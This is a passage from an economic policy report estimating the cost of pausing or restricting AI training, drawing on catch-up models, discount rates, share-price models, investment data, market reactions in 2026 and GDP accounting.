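*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario that can be used to calculate how much lost time a company recovers after a halt. It covers the 18 months from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The company's compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year even before counting AI's own contribution. If the company halts for 12 months at the start, it reaches the next milestone 12 months late but the last one only about 5 months late. If it starts the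 halt at month 12 instead, it has less time to recover and finishes about 9 months late.

The delay formula still works when parts of the gain are delayed by different amounts, as long as d is the average delay. For the early halt, the average delay across the paper's capability index is a little under 7 months. If output rose in step with that index and the gain were 5%, a 12-month halt would cost about $870 billion instead of $1.55 trillion. The scenario's numbers are assumptions, and chip supply may grow more slowly when nobody can use chips for training.

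There is little historical evidence that technologies fully catch up after an interruption. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for such cases and concluded that they are uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up, but the fast progress didn't last. A commenter suggested the naval treaties between the world wars, after which the United States built warships at an extraordinary rate. The article first found data that seemed to support this example, but rejected them because some figures were off by a factor of ten. Another commenter pointed out that the United States built those ships because it was at war. None of these cases had anything quite like AI chips, which could accumulate during a pause and then speed up progress.

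Stored-up compute could also end the halt early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have far more compute. Governments would then have less time to respond to cheating and would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, both countries gain enough to justify that spending only until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The figures are illustrative, but they are a reason for caution about estimates that set d to five years because an agreement is supposed to last that long.

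If nothing accumulates during a delay, the same work happens later and the lag is permanent. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) imagine an economy that stops all innovation for one year and then carries out the same projects as planned. It reaches every later level of productivity one year late. They use this to compare the benefits of research with its cost. If innovation raises income by g a year and the discount rate is r, a year of innovation is worth g ÷ r of GDP. With g at 1.8% and r at 5%, that is 36% of GDP, or 13 times US spending on research and development.

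The ratio of 13 holds for a growing economy because research spending would have grown too, but the 36% figure is too low to use as a sum of money. The yearly loss grows with the economy, so its present value is closer to g ÷ (r − g), or 56% of GDP. A year without any innovation therefore costs a $31 trillion economy about $17 trillion. A halt to AI training would stop only part of innovation, so its cost should be lower unless AI comes to drive most innovation.

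A regulator could also impose a permanent lag. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A rule that limited development to that eighth would keep every milestone exactly one year late. The company could use the remaining compute for customers or safety research.

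A restriction slows growth permanently only if it lasts or does lasting damage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. So if a limit on chip production halved the growth of compute, progress on this measure would run at half speed for as long as the limit lasted. The model rules out continued rapid improvement through software alone.

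Repeated short waits can also lower the rate of progress, as could happen under Amodei's proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model may assist AI research. A single 90-day delay to a 5% gain costs about $380 billion. But if developers would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, and the wait delayed each one by three months, progress would be a third slower for as long as the rule applied. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

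Barnett's argument that stopping AI would amount to stopping technological progress applies to a ban with no end date. It is little help in estimating the cost of a two-year pause, because growth would resume afterwards.

### Clancy's trillion dollars

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy estimates what it would be worth for US income per person to grow by 2.1% instead of 2% for a single year and then return to 2% growth. Clancy works at the Abundance and Growth Fund, part of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

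- Income: GDP per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1% is $90. For 340 million Americans, that is $30.6 billion a year. The average American is about 40 and will work for another 25 years, which makes $765 billion.
- Health: life expectancy usually rises by 0.1 years every year. Faster progress raises that by 5%, the same proportion as growth, and so adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, this is worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in all.

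The total is $1.24 trillion. Health gains make up nearly two-fifths of it, and their size depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. The value used here is $282,000, the bottom of a range from the US health department. The top of the range, $1.5 million, would raise the health gain to $2.6 trillion.

Clancy notes that the calculation leaves out discounting, population change and everyone not yet born, and that it keeps the $90 fixed although it should grow with the economy. He built a fuller model to fix these problems, and with its default settings it also gives $1.2 trillion. The online version, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), projects the economy over 300 years with and without the improvement. It measures welfare by a method based on work by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, which counts longer lives as well as consumption. In an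 essay of the same title, Clancy explains that the model calculates the cash payments that would leave people equally well off, year by year, without the extra progress. The final figure is the amount someone would have to invest today, at a market rate of interest, to fund all those payments.

A rough check by hand gives a similar answer. If the $30.6 billion grows by 2% a year forever and the interest rate is 5%, its present value is 30.6 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or $1.02 trillion. The extra days of life come at the end of a person's life, around forty years from now for the average American. If the value of a year of life also grows by 2% a year, discounting reduces the $479 billion to about $140 billion. The total is $1.16 trillion. The simple version overstates the health gain, but it also understates the income gain because it stops after 25 years. These errors come from the two shortcuts that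 matter most, and they nearly cancel.

An extra 0.1% of growth is a twentieth of a normal year's progress, so Clancy's trillion dollars is the value of putting the American economy permanently 18 days ahead of schedule. At that rate, a full year's lead is worth about $25 trillion. The income part alone is $15 trillion, close to the $17 trillion that Jones and Summers's reasoning gives for a lost year.

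### Krier's argument against a pause

Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, applied Clancy's result to proposals to pause AI. In a post reprinted on Marginal Revolution as *Séb Krier* (2026), he wrote that a pause would lose enormous value over time, leave more people in absolute poverty and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances. He thought some form of pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but only with very strong evidence.

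The forecasts described earlier give a rough idea of how much growth a pause would remove. Krier didn't estimate this, and Clancy's trillion dollars is not an estimate for AI. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed seem to expect AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. If half of that depends on new training, stopping all such training for a year would remove 0.25 points, two and a half times Clancy's 0.1. By Clancy's simple method, the loss would be $1.9 trillion in income, plus $1.2 trillion in health if medical progress slows in the same proportion.

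One reply to Krier is that this calculation treats the loss as permanent. Clancy assumes that growth returns to 2% after a brief acceleration, which leaves the economy permanently larger. Applied to a pause, the same assumption means that the economy never catches up. If developers made up the 0.25% within a year of the halt, the income loss would be $78 billion instead of $1.9 trillion. Full catch-up is unlikely, so the true figure should lie between the two, but how much of the loss is recovered affects the estimate more than any other number in the calculation.

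Another reply is that the calculation counts only the benefits of progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) finds that the effect of moving all kinds of progress ahead by a year depends on how humanity's history ends. The same reasoning applies to a delay. Suppose the quality of life would be 10, 11, 12 and 13 in humanity's last four years. If a natural disaster ends everything on a fixed date, a one-year delay changes this to 10, 10, 11 and 12, a loss of 3 points, because people swap a year at 13 for another year at 10. But if progress leads to an invention that ends humanity, the delay also postpones the end by a year. People then get 10, 10, 11, 12 and 13, a gain of 10 points.

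This difference doesn't appear in models with no end date, because they have no final year to lose or gain. The essay takes no position on which ending is more likely. It also considers delaying or advancing everything at once, whereas an AI pause would delay some technologies while others, including protective ones, continued. Its example therefore shows only that the economic part alone can't tell us whether the total is positive or negative, not that a pause would be beneficial.

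### The discount rate and the end of the forecast

The table below compares two losses at different discount rates, assuming the economy grows by 2% a year. The first is a one-year delay to a 5% gain that arrives over ten years. The second is the permanent loss of Clancy's 0.1% of income, excluding health.

| Discount rate | Delay to a 5% gain | Permanent 0.1% loss, first 50 years | Permanent 0.1% loss, first 300 years | Permanent 0.1% loss, no end date |
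|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1.19 trillion | $0.56 trillion | $0.61 trillion | $0.61 trillion |
| 5% | $1.32 trillion | $0.79 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 3% | $1.47 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2% | $1.55 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $9.2 trillion | No limit |
| 1% | $1.64 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $58 trillion | No limit |

The discount rate hardly affects the estimated cost of a temporary delay, but it largely determines the cost of a permanent loss. Moving from 7% to 2% raises the cost of a permanent loss, counted over 300 years, fifteenfold. Official practice doesn't settle which rate to use. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the White House budget office recommended 2% in 2023. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the office withdrew that guidance in February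 2025 and restored the 2003 version, under which many analysts had used 3%. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* shows that the government uses 7% in its accounts of the current deregulation programme. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* objected to the 2023 change, arguing that any such rate is an ethical choice that no formula can make objective.

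When the economy grows faster than the discount rate, each year's loss is larger than the last, even after discounting. The total then grows without limit, so the estimate depends on how many years the forecaster counts. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and a restriction puts it permanently one year behind. At a discount rate of 5%, the loss is about $37 trillion over ten years, $100 trillion over twenty and $204 trillion over thirty. Sytsma's RAND estimate that starting a year earlier is worth 60% of GDP also depends on its cut-off, 2045.

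Such totals usually come from changing the growth rate without updating the discount rate. If people expect to be much richer in future, an extra dollar will mean less to them then, so they demand a higher return to save. When Open Philanthropy extended the method of Jones and Summers, it valued income with a logarithmic formula, in which 1% more income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Under that formula, the right discount rate for money is the growth rate plus an allowance for impatience, so it exceeds growth if people are at all impatient. With impatience of 1% a year, a permanent loss of 1% of income costs one year's GDP, $31 trillion, whether the economy grows by 2% or by 20%. Fast growth still makes a delay expensive, because each year of delay costs a larger share of income.

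A forecast that stops too early can overstate the cost of a delay. In the strictest policy that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines, a company spends a year entirely on safety research and then develops its models a year behind schedule, with nothing for customers until month 30. After that, services return to normal. Because compute doubles every six months, most of the services in any five-year period come near its end, so customers lose all of the services over two years but only 13% over five.

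## What share prices and investment imply

Because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect from AI, some analysts estimate the cost of a restriction by predicting how far shares would fall. Others work backwards from share prices or corporate investment to the growth that investors or managers must expect. Unlike survey respondents, people who trade shares or build data centres have money at stake. But they care about profits, and a company can lose much of its value without any loss of national output.

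### From profits to prices and back

The simplest pricing formula assumes that dividends, the payments a company makes to its shareholders, grow at a steady rate forever:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the return investors require (the interest rate on safe bonds plus a premium for risk), and g is the growth rate of dividends. A share that will pay $2 next year is worth $50 if investors require 8% and expect 4% growth. If they come to expect only 3% growth, the price falls to $40. It also falls to $40 if they still expect 4% growth but require a return of 9%. Someone who sees only the fall in price can't tell whether expected growth fell or the required return rose.

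*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the formula in reverse. S&P 500 dividends were 1.06% of share prices in May 2026. The paper assumes that investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, made up of roughly 2.7% from safe bonds plus 5% for risk, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year forever. With a risk premium of 3%, the required growth would be 4.6%, and we can't work out from the share price which premium is right. Companies also buy back their own shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share even if total profits stay the same, so some of the 7% is not economic growth.

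Because r and g are so close, small changes in expectations move the price a lot. A one-point fall in expected growth would roughly halve it.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* describes a general problem with such inferences, which the economist Eugene Fama pointed out. If an AI share looks too expensive, either investors are wrong or the analyst's model has left something out. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, suggests one possible omission. People may buy AI shares as insurance against a future in which AI takes away their income, and pay more than the expected profits alone would justify. (AI agents wrote all of that paper except its preface.)

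### McCluskey's two-year pause

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, the investor who expects even frozen models to speed up growth, published a model of a pause on the blog Bayesian Investor. McCluskey wanted to protect personal investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In the scenario, an international agency restricts all large data centres for two years from the start of 2028. The main assumptions are:

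- Spending on training falls by 90% at once, although cheaper compute leads customers to buy more inference.
- AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the unrestricted speed during the pause, and at half that speed afterwards because some regulation remains.
- Without a pause, GDP growth gradually rises to 30% a year by 2040. McCluskey offers this as what markets would predict in 2028, not as a personal forecast.
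- Interest rates in 2029 are about 7% with a pause and 11% without one, because a fast-growing AI industry would borrow heavily.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with a pause | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $604 billion |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
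| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $25.0 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $26.0 trillion | $174.6 trillion |

The lost revenue up to 2040 has a present value of $112 trillion. When the pause begins, the shares of large American companies lose 27.8% of their value, or $20 trillion. A year later they are still down 17.6%.

| Part of the market | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
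|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers (owners of the largest data centres) | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | 12% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

McCluskey estimates that the market would regain $7.3 trillion within a year, assuming that investors over-react at first as they become more cautious and lenders force those who bought shares with borrowed money to sell. More than half of the recovery would be in companies outside AI.

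### What drives the result

The two years of the pause account for only $1.8 trillion of lost revenue. The undiscounted loss up to 2040 is about $543 trillion, and 70% of it falls in the last three years. After discounting, those years still make up more than half of the total. The $112 trillion estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of how large the AI industry would be a decade after the pause.

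That forecast is extreme. If US growth rose evenly to 30% between 2028 and 2040, GDP would reach roughly $240 trillion, and AI revenue would equal more than four-fifths of it. Even with some sales abroad, the model requires AI to take over most of the economy within fourteen years. The estimated loss also depends heavily on the discount rate. The $112 trillion figure implies a rate of about 16% to 18% if McCluskey discounts to 2028. At the 11% interest rate, the same losses would be worth more than $170 trillion.

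The length of the pause hardly matters, as the first row below shows.

| Assumption | Values tested | Immediate fall in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | 1, 2 or 4 years | 27.5%, 27.8%, 29.6% |
| Speed of progress after the pause, relative to no regulation | 75%, 50% or 30% | 24.5%, 27.8%, 30.3% |
| Training dependence | 25%, 50% or 80% | 22.2%, 27.8%, 31.2% |
| AI's centrality to economic growth, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.4, 0.7 or 0.95 | 22.5%, 27.8%, 31.8% |
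| Yearly growth in the supply of compute | 40%, 63% slowing to 40%, or 80% | 24.1%, 27.8%, 30.8% |

In the first year of the pause, revenue falls by 2% instead of growing by 63%, probably because chipmakers lose most of their training orders at once. In the second year it grows by 33%, not much less than the 38% in the first year after the pause, so a second year of restrictions adds little. From 2030 onwards, revenue grows at 65% of its unrestricted rate, so it falls further behind each year.

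We can separate the two effects using the model's growth rates. If the pause happened but growth then returned to the unrestricted rate, the loss would be about $326 trillion. If there were no pause but the slower growth still began in 2030, the loss would be about $433 trillion. These losses overlap, so they add up to more than the combined loss of $543 trillion. The assumed rules after the pause therefore cost more than the pause itself. Even the $326 trillion figure rests on the assumption that AI revenue stays permanently at half of what it would have been.

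Raising training dependence from 25% to 80% increases the fall in share prices by only two-fifths, although it would more than triple the gross loss of output. Much of the fall in share prices must therefore come from other assumptions, such as the initial over-reaction. Shares fall by 18.9%, or $14 trillion, when training dependence and AI's centrality are both at their lowest values, and by 35.9%, or $26 trillion, when both are at their highest. McCluskey describes some of the assumptions as fairly arbitrary and asks readers to focus on how the results depend on them.

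### The $840 trillion figure

McCluskey's output also lists an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the market value of the AI sector. That can't be a fall in share prices, because the whole market is worth $72 trillion before the pause, including $37 trillion for AI companies.

The figure is exactly 7.5 times the $112 trillion of lost revenue, which is a thirteen-year total. Investors often value a company at a multiple of one year's sales, and 7.5 would be plausible for a fast-growing company. Because that multiple already reflects expected future sales, applying it to a thirteen-year total seems to count those sales twice.

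The $840 trillion figure is best ignored. A better conversion would multiply the lost revenue by the share companies would have kept as profit. At an 18% profit margin, $112 trillion of revenue is worth $20 trillion to shareholders, the same as the predicted fall in the market. The match may be a coincidence, since the calculation ignores profits after 2040 and the predicted fall includes companies outside AI.

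### Why lost market value is not lost output

The $20 trillion fall in share prices is eleven times the revenue that AI companies lose during the pause. Most of the difference comes from profits that investors had expected in later years. But even a correct forecast of those profits would not measure lost output.

When one company loses, others often gain. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones and was far cheaper to use. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Yet cheaper AI should raise the output of everyone who uses it. Over the next eighteen months, AI use grew substantially and demand for the chips did not decline.

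AI can also transfer income from workers to shareholders. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI services that cost $6 million. Its profits rise by $4 million and the AI companies gain $6 million in revenue, but output stays the same until the former staff find other work. A restriction that prevented this replacement would lower the value of the firm and the AI companies but, at first, leave output unchanged.

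Share prices can fall without any change in expected profits. Nvidia's shares traded at 16 times the next year's expected profits in September 2026, according to NDTV, against an average of 33 over the previous four years. At the same level of profit, that drop roughly halves the price. Lower interest rates can raise prices, also without any change in expected profits. In McCluskey's model, a profit of $100 ten years away is worth $35 at the 11% rate without a pause and $51 at the 7% rate with one. The lower rate helps companies outside AI whose prospects have hardly changed.

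Adding up revenue along a supply chain also counts the same work several times. A law firm might pay $100 for AI software. The software company pays $60 of that to an AI developer, which pays $45 to a data-centre owner, which pays $30 to a chipmaker. The four suppliers report $235 in revenue between them, but they contribute at most $100 to GDP. McCluskey's AI revenue figure could include this double counting.

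### Working back from AI investment

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much growth the companies building data centres must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. They assume the companies expect at least to break even, and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending.

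In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. They find the rise in four steps:

1. A quarter of the equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, the companies owned 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they invest $2.45 trillion, or 3.95 times that amount.
3. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies expand their equipment from 1 to m in the first year, while also replacing the 0.25 that wore out. In each of the next three years they replace 0.25m. Total investment is 0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m, or 1.75m − 0.75.
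4. Setting this equal to 3.95 gives m = 2.7.

Before this boom, the AI sector made up about 3.1% of the economy. Making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter's full calculation gives 5.4% by 2030, or $1.7 trillion a year, which is close to the Goldman Sachs baseline. They then add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and the same chance of one in 2030.

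| Further booms | Probability | Gain in GDP | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter don't model a restriction, but the table gives a way to estimate its cost. If a halt to training prevented both further booms but not the first, the average loss would be about 20% of GDP, or $6.3 trillion a year. However, Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not derive it from the investment data. With a 10% chance each year, the average loss would be 3% of GDP, or just under $1 trillion.

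The spending data support only the first boom, and in the model that boom took place before 2024, so a later halt could not prevent it. In reality, companies are probably building some data centres for models that nobody has trained yet, and a halt would threaten the returns on those data centres. The investment figures don't show how much of the spending goes to them.

The break-even assumption is also open to question. If companies could justify only half of the $2.45 trillion, m would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 and the gain in GDP from about 5% to 1.7%. The gain falls by two-thirds because $620 billion of the spending only replaces worn-out equipment. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers might all be too optimistic, as managers were when companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Competition can also lead companies to overbuild without any excess optimism. If the winner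 takes most of the market, each company may build enough to serve customers that only one of them can have.

To check for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company alone and get productivity gains ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This doesn't answer the objection, because all five companies could still be counting on the same customers. On the other hand, if companies expect large profits, or hold back investment to keep prices high, the implied boom would be bigger than it is under the break-even assumption.

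Investors can also lose money on something that benefits the country. American companies had built 254,000 miles of railway by 1916 and later abandoned about 63% of it over several decades, but GDP per person had nearly tripled during the railway era.

Another weak point is the definition of AI equipment, because the $155 billion for 2022 includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If only half of it was for AI, the first boom would be larger (4.4 times) but would start from a smaller sector, so the gain in GDP would still be about 5%. But the gain with two further booms would more than double, from 58% to nearly 130%. The investment data therefore give a fairly stable estimate of the first boom but very little information about the later ones.

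### Market reactions to calls for a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's call to pace AI development, the S&P 500 fell by 0.48%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). That is a loss of around $330 billion. An index of chipmakers fell by 5.9% and Nvidia by 3.4%. But Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reported that more S&P 500 shares rose than fell. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) reported that software shares rose by 3.3%. They had fallen in earlier sessions because investors feared competition from AI companies.

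Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the largest buyers of chips, also rose that morning, each by between 1% and 2%, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and earn money from the ones they had. Max Kettner of the bank HSBC also thought a slower build-out could eventually help AI companies' profits, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026).

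The rise in three hyperscalers' shares seems to be only weak evidence against McCluskey's model, in which hyperscalers lose a third of their value in a pause, because Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a two-year halt, and nobody had imposed any restriction. Luria doubted that the developers were slowing down, since none had announced a moratorium on training. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected even a pause to make little difference to growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

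A share price moves only as far as expectations change:

fall in price = rise in the probability of a restriction × loss of value if it happens

A fall in share prices gives only the product of the rise in the probability of a restriction and the loss the restriction would cause shareholders. A fall of 0.5% fits a 10-point rise in probability if the restriction would cost shareholders 5%. It fits a rise of just under 2 points equally well if the restriction would cost them 27.8%, as McCluskey predicts.

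Other news also moved prices that day. Oil prices jumped after an attack on Saudi Arabia's energy infrastructure, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. RTTNews attributed the path of the main indexes largely to oil. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, but OpenAI had also just postponed its initial public offering. Other news can hide part of a reaction as well as exaggerate it, as Taboga warns about the DeepSeek episode, so the observed fall is not an upper limit on the reaction.

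The losses soon disappeared. On 21 September the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record, and the S&P 500 was 1.4% above its level before Amodei's essay. STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026) credited lower oil prices and bond yields as well as new enthusiasm for AI. Investors may still have been worried about a slowdown, since good news elsewhere could have outweighed that worry.

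On 28 September, the first trading day after news of OpenAI's training pause, the S&P 500 fell by 0.8%. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026) attributed the fall to bond yields, which had reached their highest level since 2007. Shares in Nvidia, the company most exposed to a fall in AI training, rose after it announced a record share buyback.

Doubts about AI's profits have moved Nvidia's share price more than the call for a slowdown did. On 4 December its shares fell by nearly 8% after reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets and that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). The consultancy Capital Economics expected an AI bubble to burst in 2027 and take more than 20% off the S&P 500, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs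 call for industry slowdown*. Even without any restriction on AI, that fall would be almost as large as the one McCluskey predicts from a pause. If a restriction coincided with such a crash, people could easily blame the restriction for losses that would have happened anyway.

Italy provides a rare example of an actual restriction, although the restriction applied to using AI rather than training it. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT for about four weeks. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. Some of that gap could reflect gains for the less exposed firms. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) cites their estimate that the Italian market as a whole lost about 2.5% during the ban.

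Lost output during the ban can't explain a fall of that size. If shares cost ten times a year's profits, the market should have lost less than 1% even if every Italian company had earned nothing for four weeks. Either investors feared that the ban would last much longer or spread to other AI services, or something else pushed prices down.

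## From gross loss to net loss of output

Cancelling a dollar of AI investment usually reduces output by much less than a dollar. Much of the equipment is imported, and the builders, engineers and power stations that would have served data centres can serve other customers. People often count the full dollar as lost because investment, unlike share prices, is part of GDP.

Suppose a restriction cuts AI investment in the United States by $300 billion in one year. That is about 1% of GDP, and two-fifths of what forecasters expected the five largest data-centre builders to invest worldwide in 2026. The net loss of output in that year is roughly

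net loss = cut × (1 − imported share) × (1 − replaced share) × multiplier

The replaced share is the part of the lost domestic production that the released workers, power and capital make up elsewhere within the year. The multiplier allows for slack, or idle workers and equipment, because in a slump people who lose income spend less, so others lose income too.

| Assumption | Low loss | Middle | High loss | Net loss if only this assumption varies |
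|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported share | 80% | 50% | 20% | $30–120 billion |
| Replaced share | 75% | 50% | 25% | $38–113 billion |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | $75–113 billion |
| Net loss | $15 billion | $75 billion | $270 billion | |

In the middle column, imports reduce the $300 billion to $150 billion, and other production reduces that to $75 billion, or 0.24% of GDP.

### Imported equipment

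Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up what people, companies and governments in a country buy, plus exports, minus imports. When a company installs a $3 million server from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, so neither buying the server nor cancelling the order changes GDP.

Subtracting imports of AI equipment from GDP only cancels the same equipment's entry under investment, and without the AI boom both entries would disappear. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reported that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and wrongly concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back.

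Estimates of the imported share vary widely from quarter to quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, adds up what software, data centres, power facilities and computers contribute to growth, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the estimated contribution in the last quarter of 2025 was 0.75 percentage points before imports and 0.14 after, so imports cancelled 81% of it. In the next quarter imports cancelled only 38%, which left 0.73 points. Trade statistics don't show which imported computers go into AI data centres, and a server can arrive in one quarter and count as investment in the next.

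The price of a data centre gives a rough check on the imported share. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself accounts for 67% of that, which would be the imported share if every rack came from abroad and everything else were domestic. The actual share should be somewhat lower, because part of the price is profit for American chip designers such as Nvidia. Official statistics may not fully record that profit as an American export, in which case they subtract too much for imports.

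The companies' own investment totals cover the whole world, so anyone who starts from them has to make another correction first. Microsoft planned to invest roughly $80 billion in its 2025 financial year, but said only that more than half would be in the United States.

### What the released resources would produce

One of the few figures for this step comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other sectors might then have made up about half of what the boom provided (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The middle column applies that half to domestic production. However, Furman was describing the boost before subtracting imports. Half of the full $300 billion would replace all of the lost domestic production, making the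 net loss zero.

There is plenty of evidence that AI competes with other activity for resources. Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, notes that other business investment was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row, up to the start of 2026. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

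In their Federal Reserve paper, Carollo and colleagues found that data-centre investment rose sharply while prices for inputs such as memory chips surged. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that consumer memory prices rose by more than 170% in a year as AI firms outbid other customers. A factory that stops making memory for data centres can make it for phones and cars. If $300 billion of demand disappeared, prices would fall and other buyers could buy more with the same money.

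But AI isn't the only reason other sectors are weak. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, which Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* attributes to high mortgage rates. AI borrowing may have pushed those rates up, although The National Memo's commentator suspects that investors just expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Deportations have reduced the number of builders, and chip factory construction slowed after a federal subsidy programme wound down. A fall in AI investment would not reverse either change.

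Other production replaces more of the lost output over time, perhaps 25% in the first year and close to 100% several years later. An electrician can move from a data centre to a hospital within weeks, but a half-built data centre can't be converted into flats. Multiplying the first-year loss by the length of a restriction would therefore overstate the total.

### Slack and the risk of recession

The US economy had little slack at the end of 2026. Unemployment fell to 4% in November, and the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise interest rates in December to fight inflation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). A central bank in that position can respond to a fall in investment by raising rates less, which helps home buyers and other borrowers. This supports a multiplier of about 1, although the case is not overwhelming because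 employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November.

If the restriction came during a slump, released workers would find fewer openings and the central bank might be less able to help. The high column roughly represents this case, with a net loss almost as large as the original cut.

In November 2026, Capital Economics published two analyses of what would happen if investors retreated from AI, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Neil Shearing, its chief economist, estimated that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, or roughly $90 billion, which is not far from the middle estimate of $75 billion. Stephen Brown, who covers North America, thought a recession unlikely if demand for AI services stayed firm. He reasoned that developers would carry on with data centres already under way because they take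 so long to build, and that the boom has created few technology jobs that could disappear.

Both economists were considering a voluntary retreat from investment. A legal ban could stop projects immediately, and Brown listed restrictions on data centres as a separate risk to investment.

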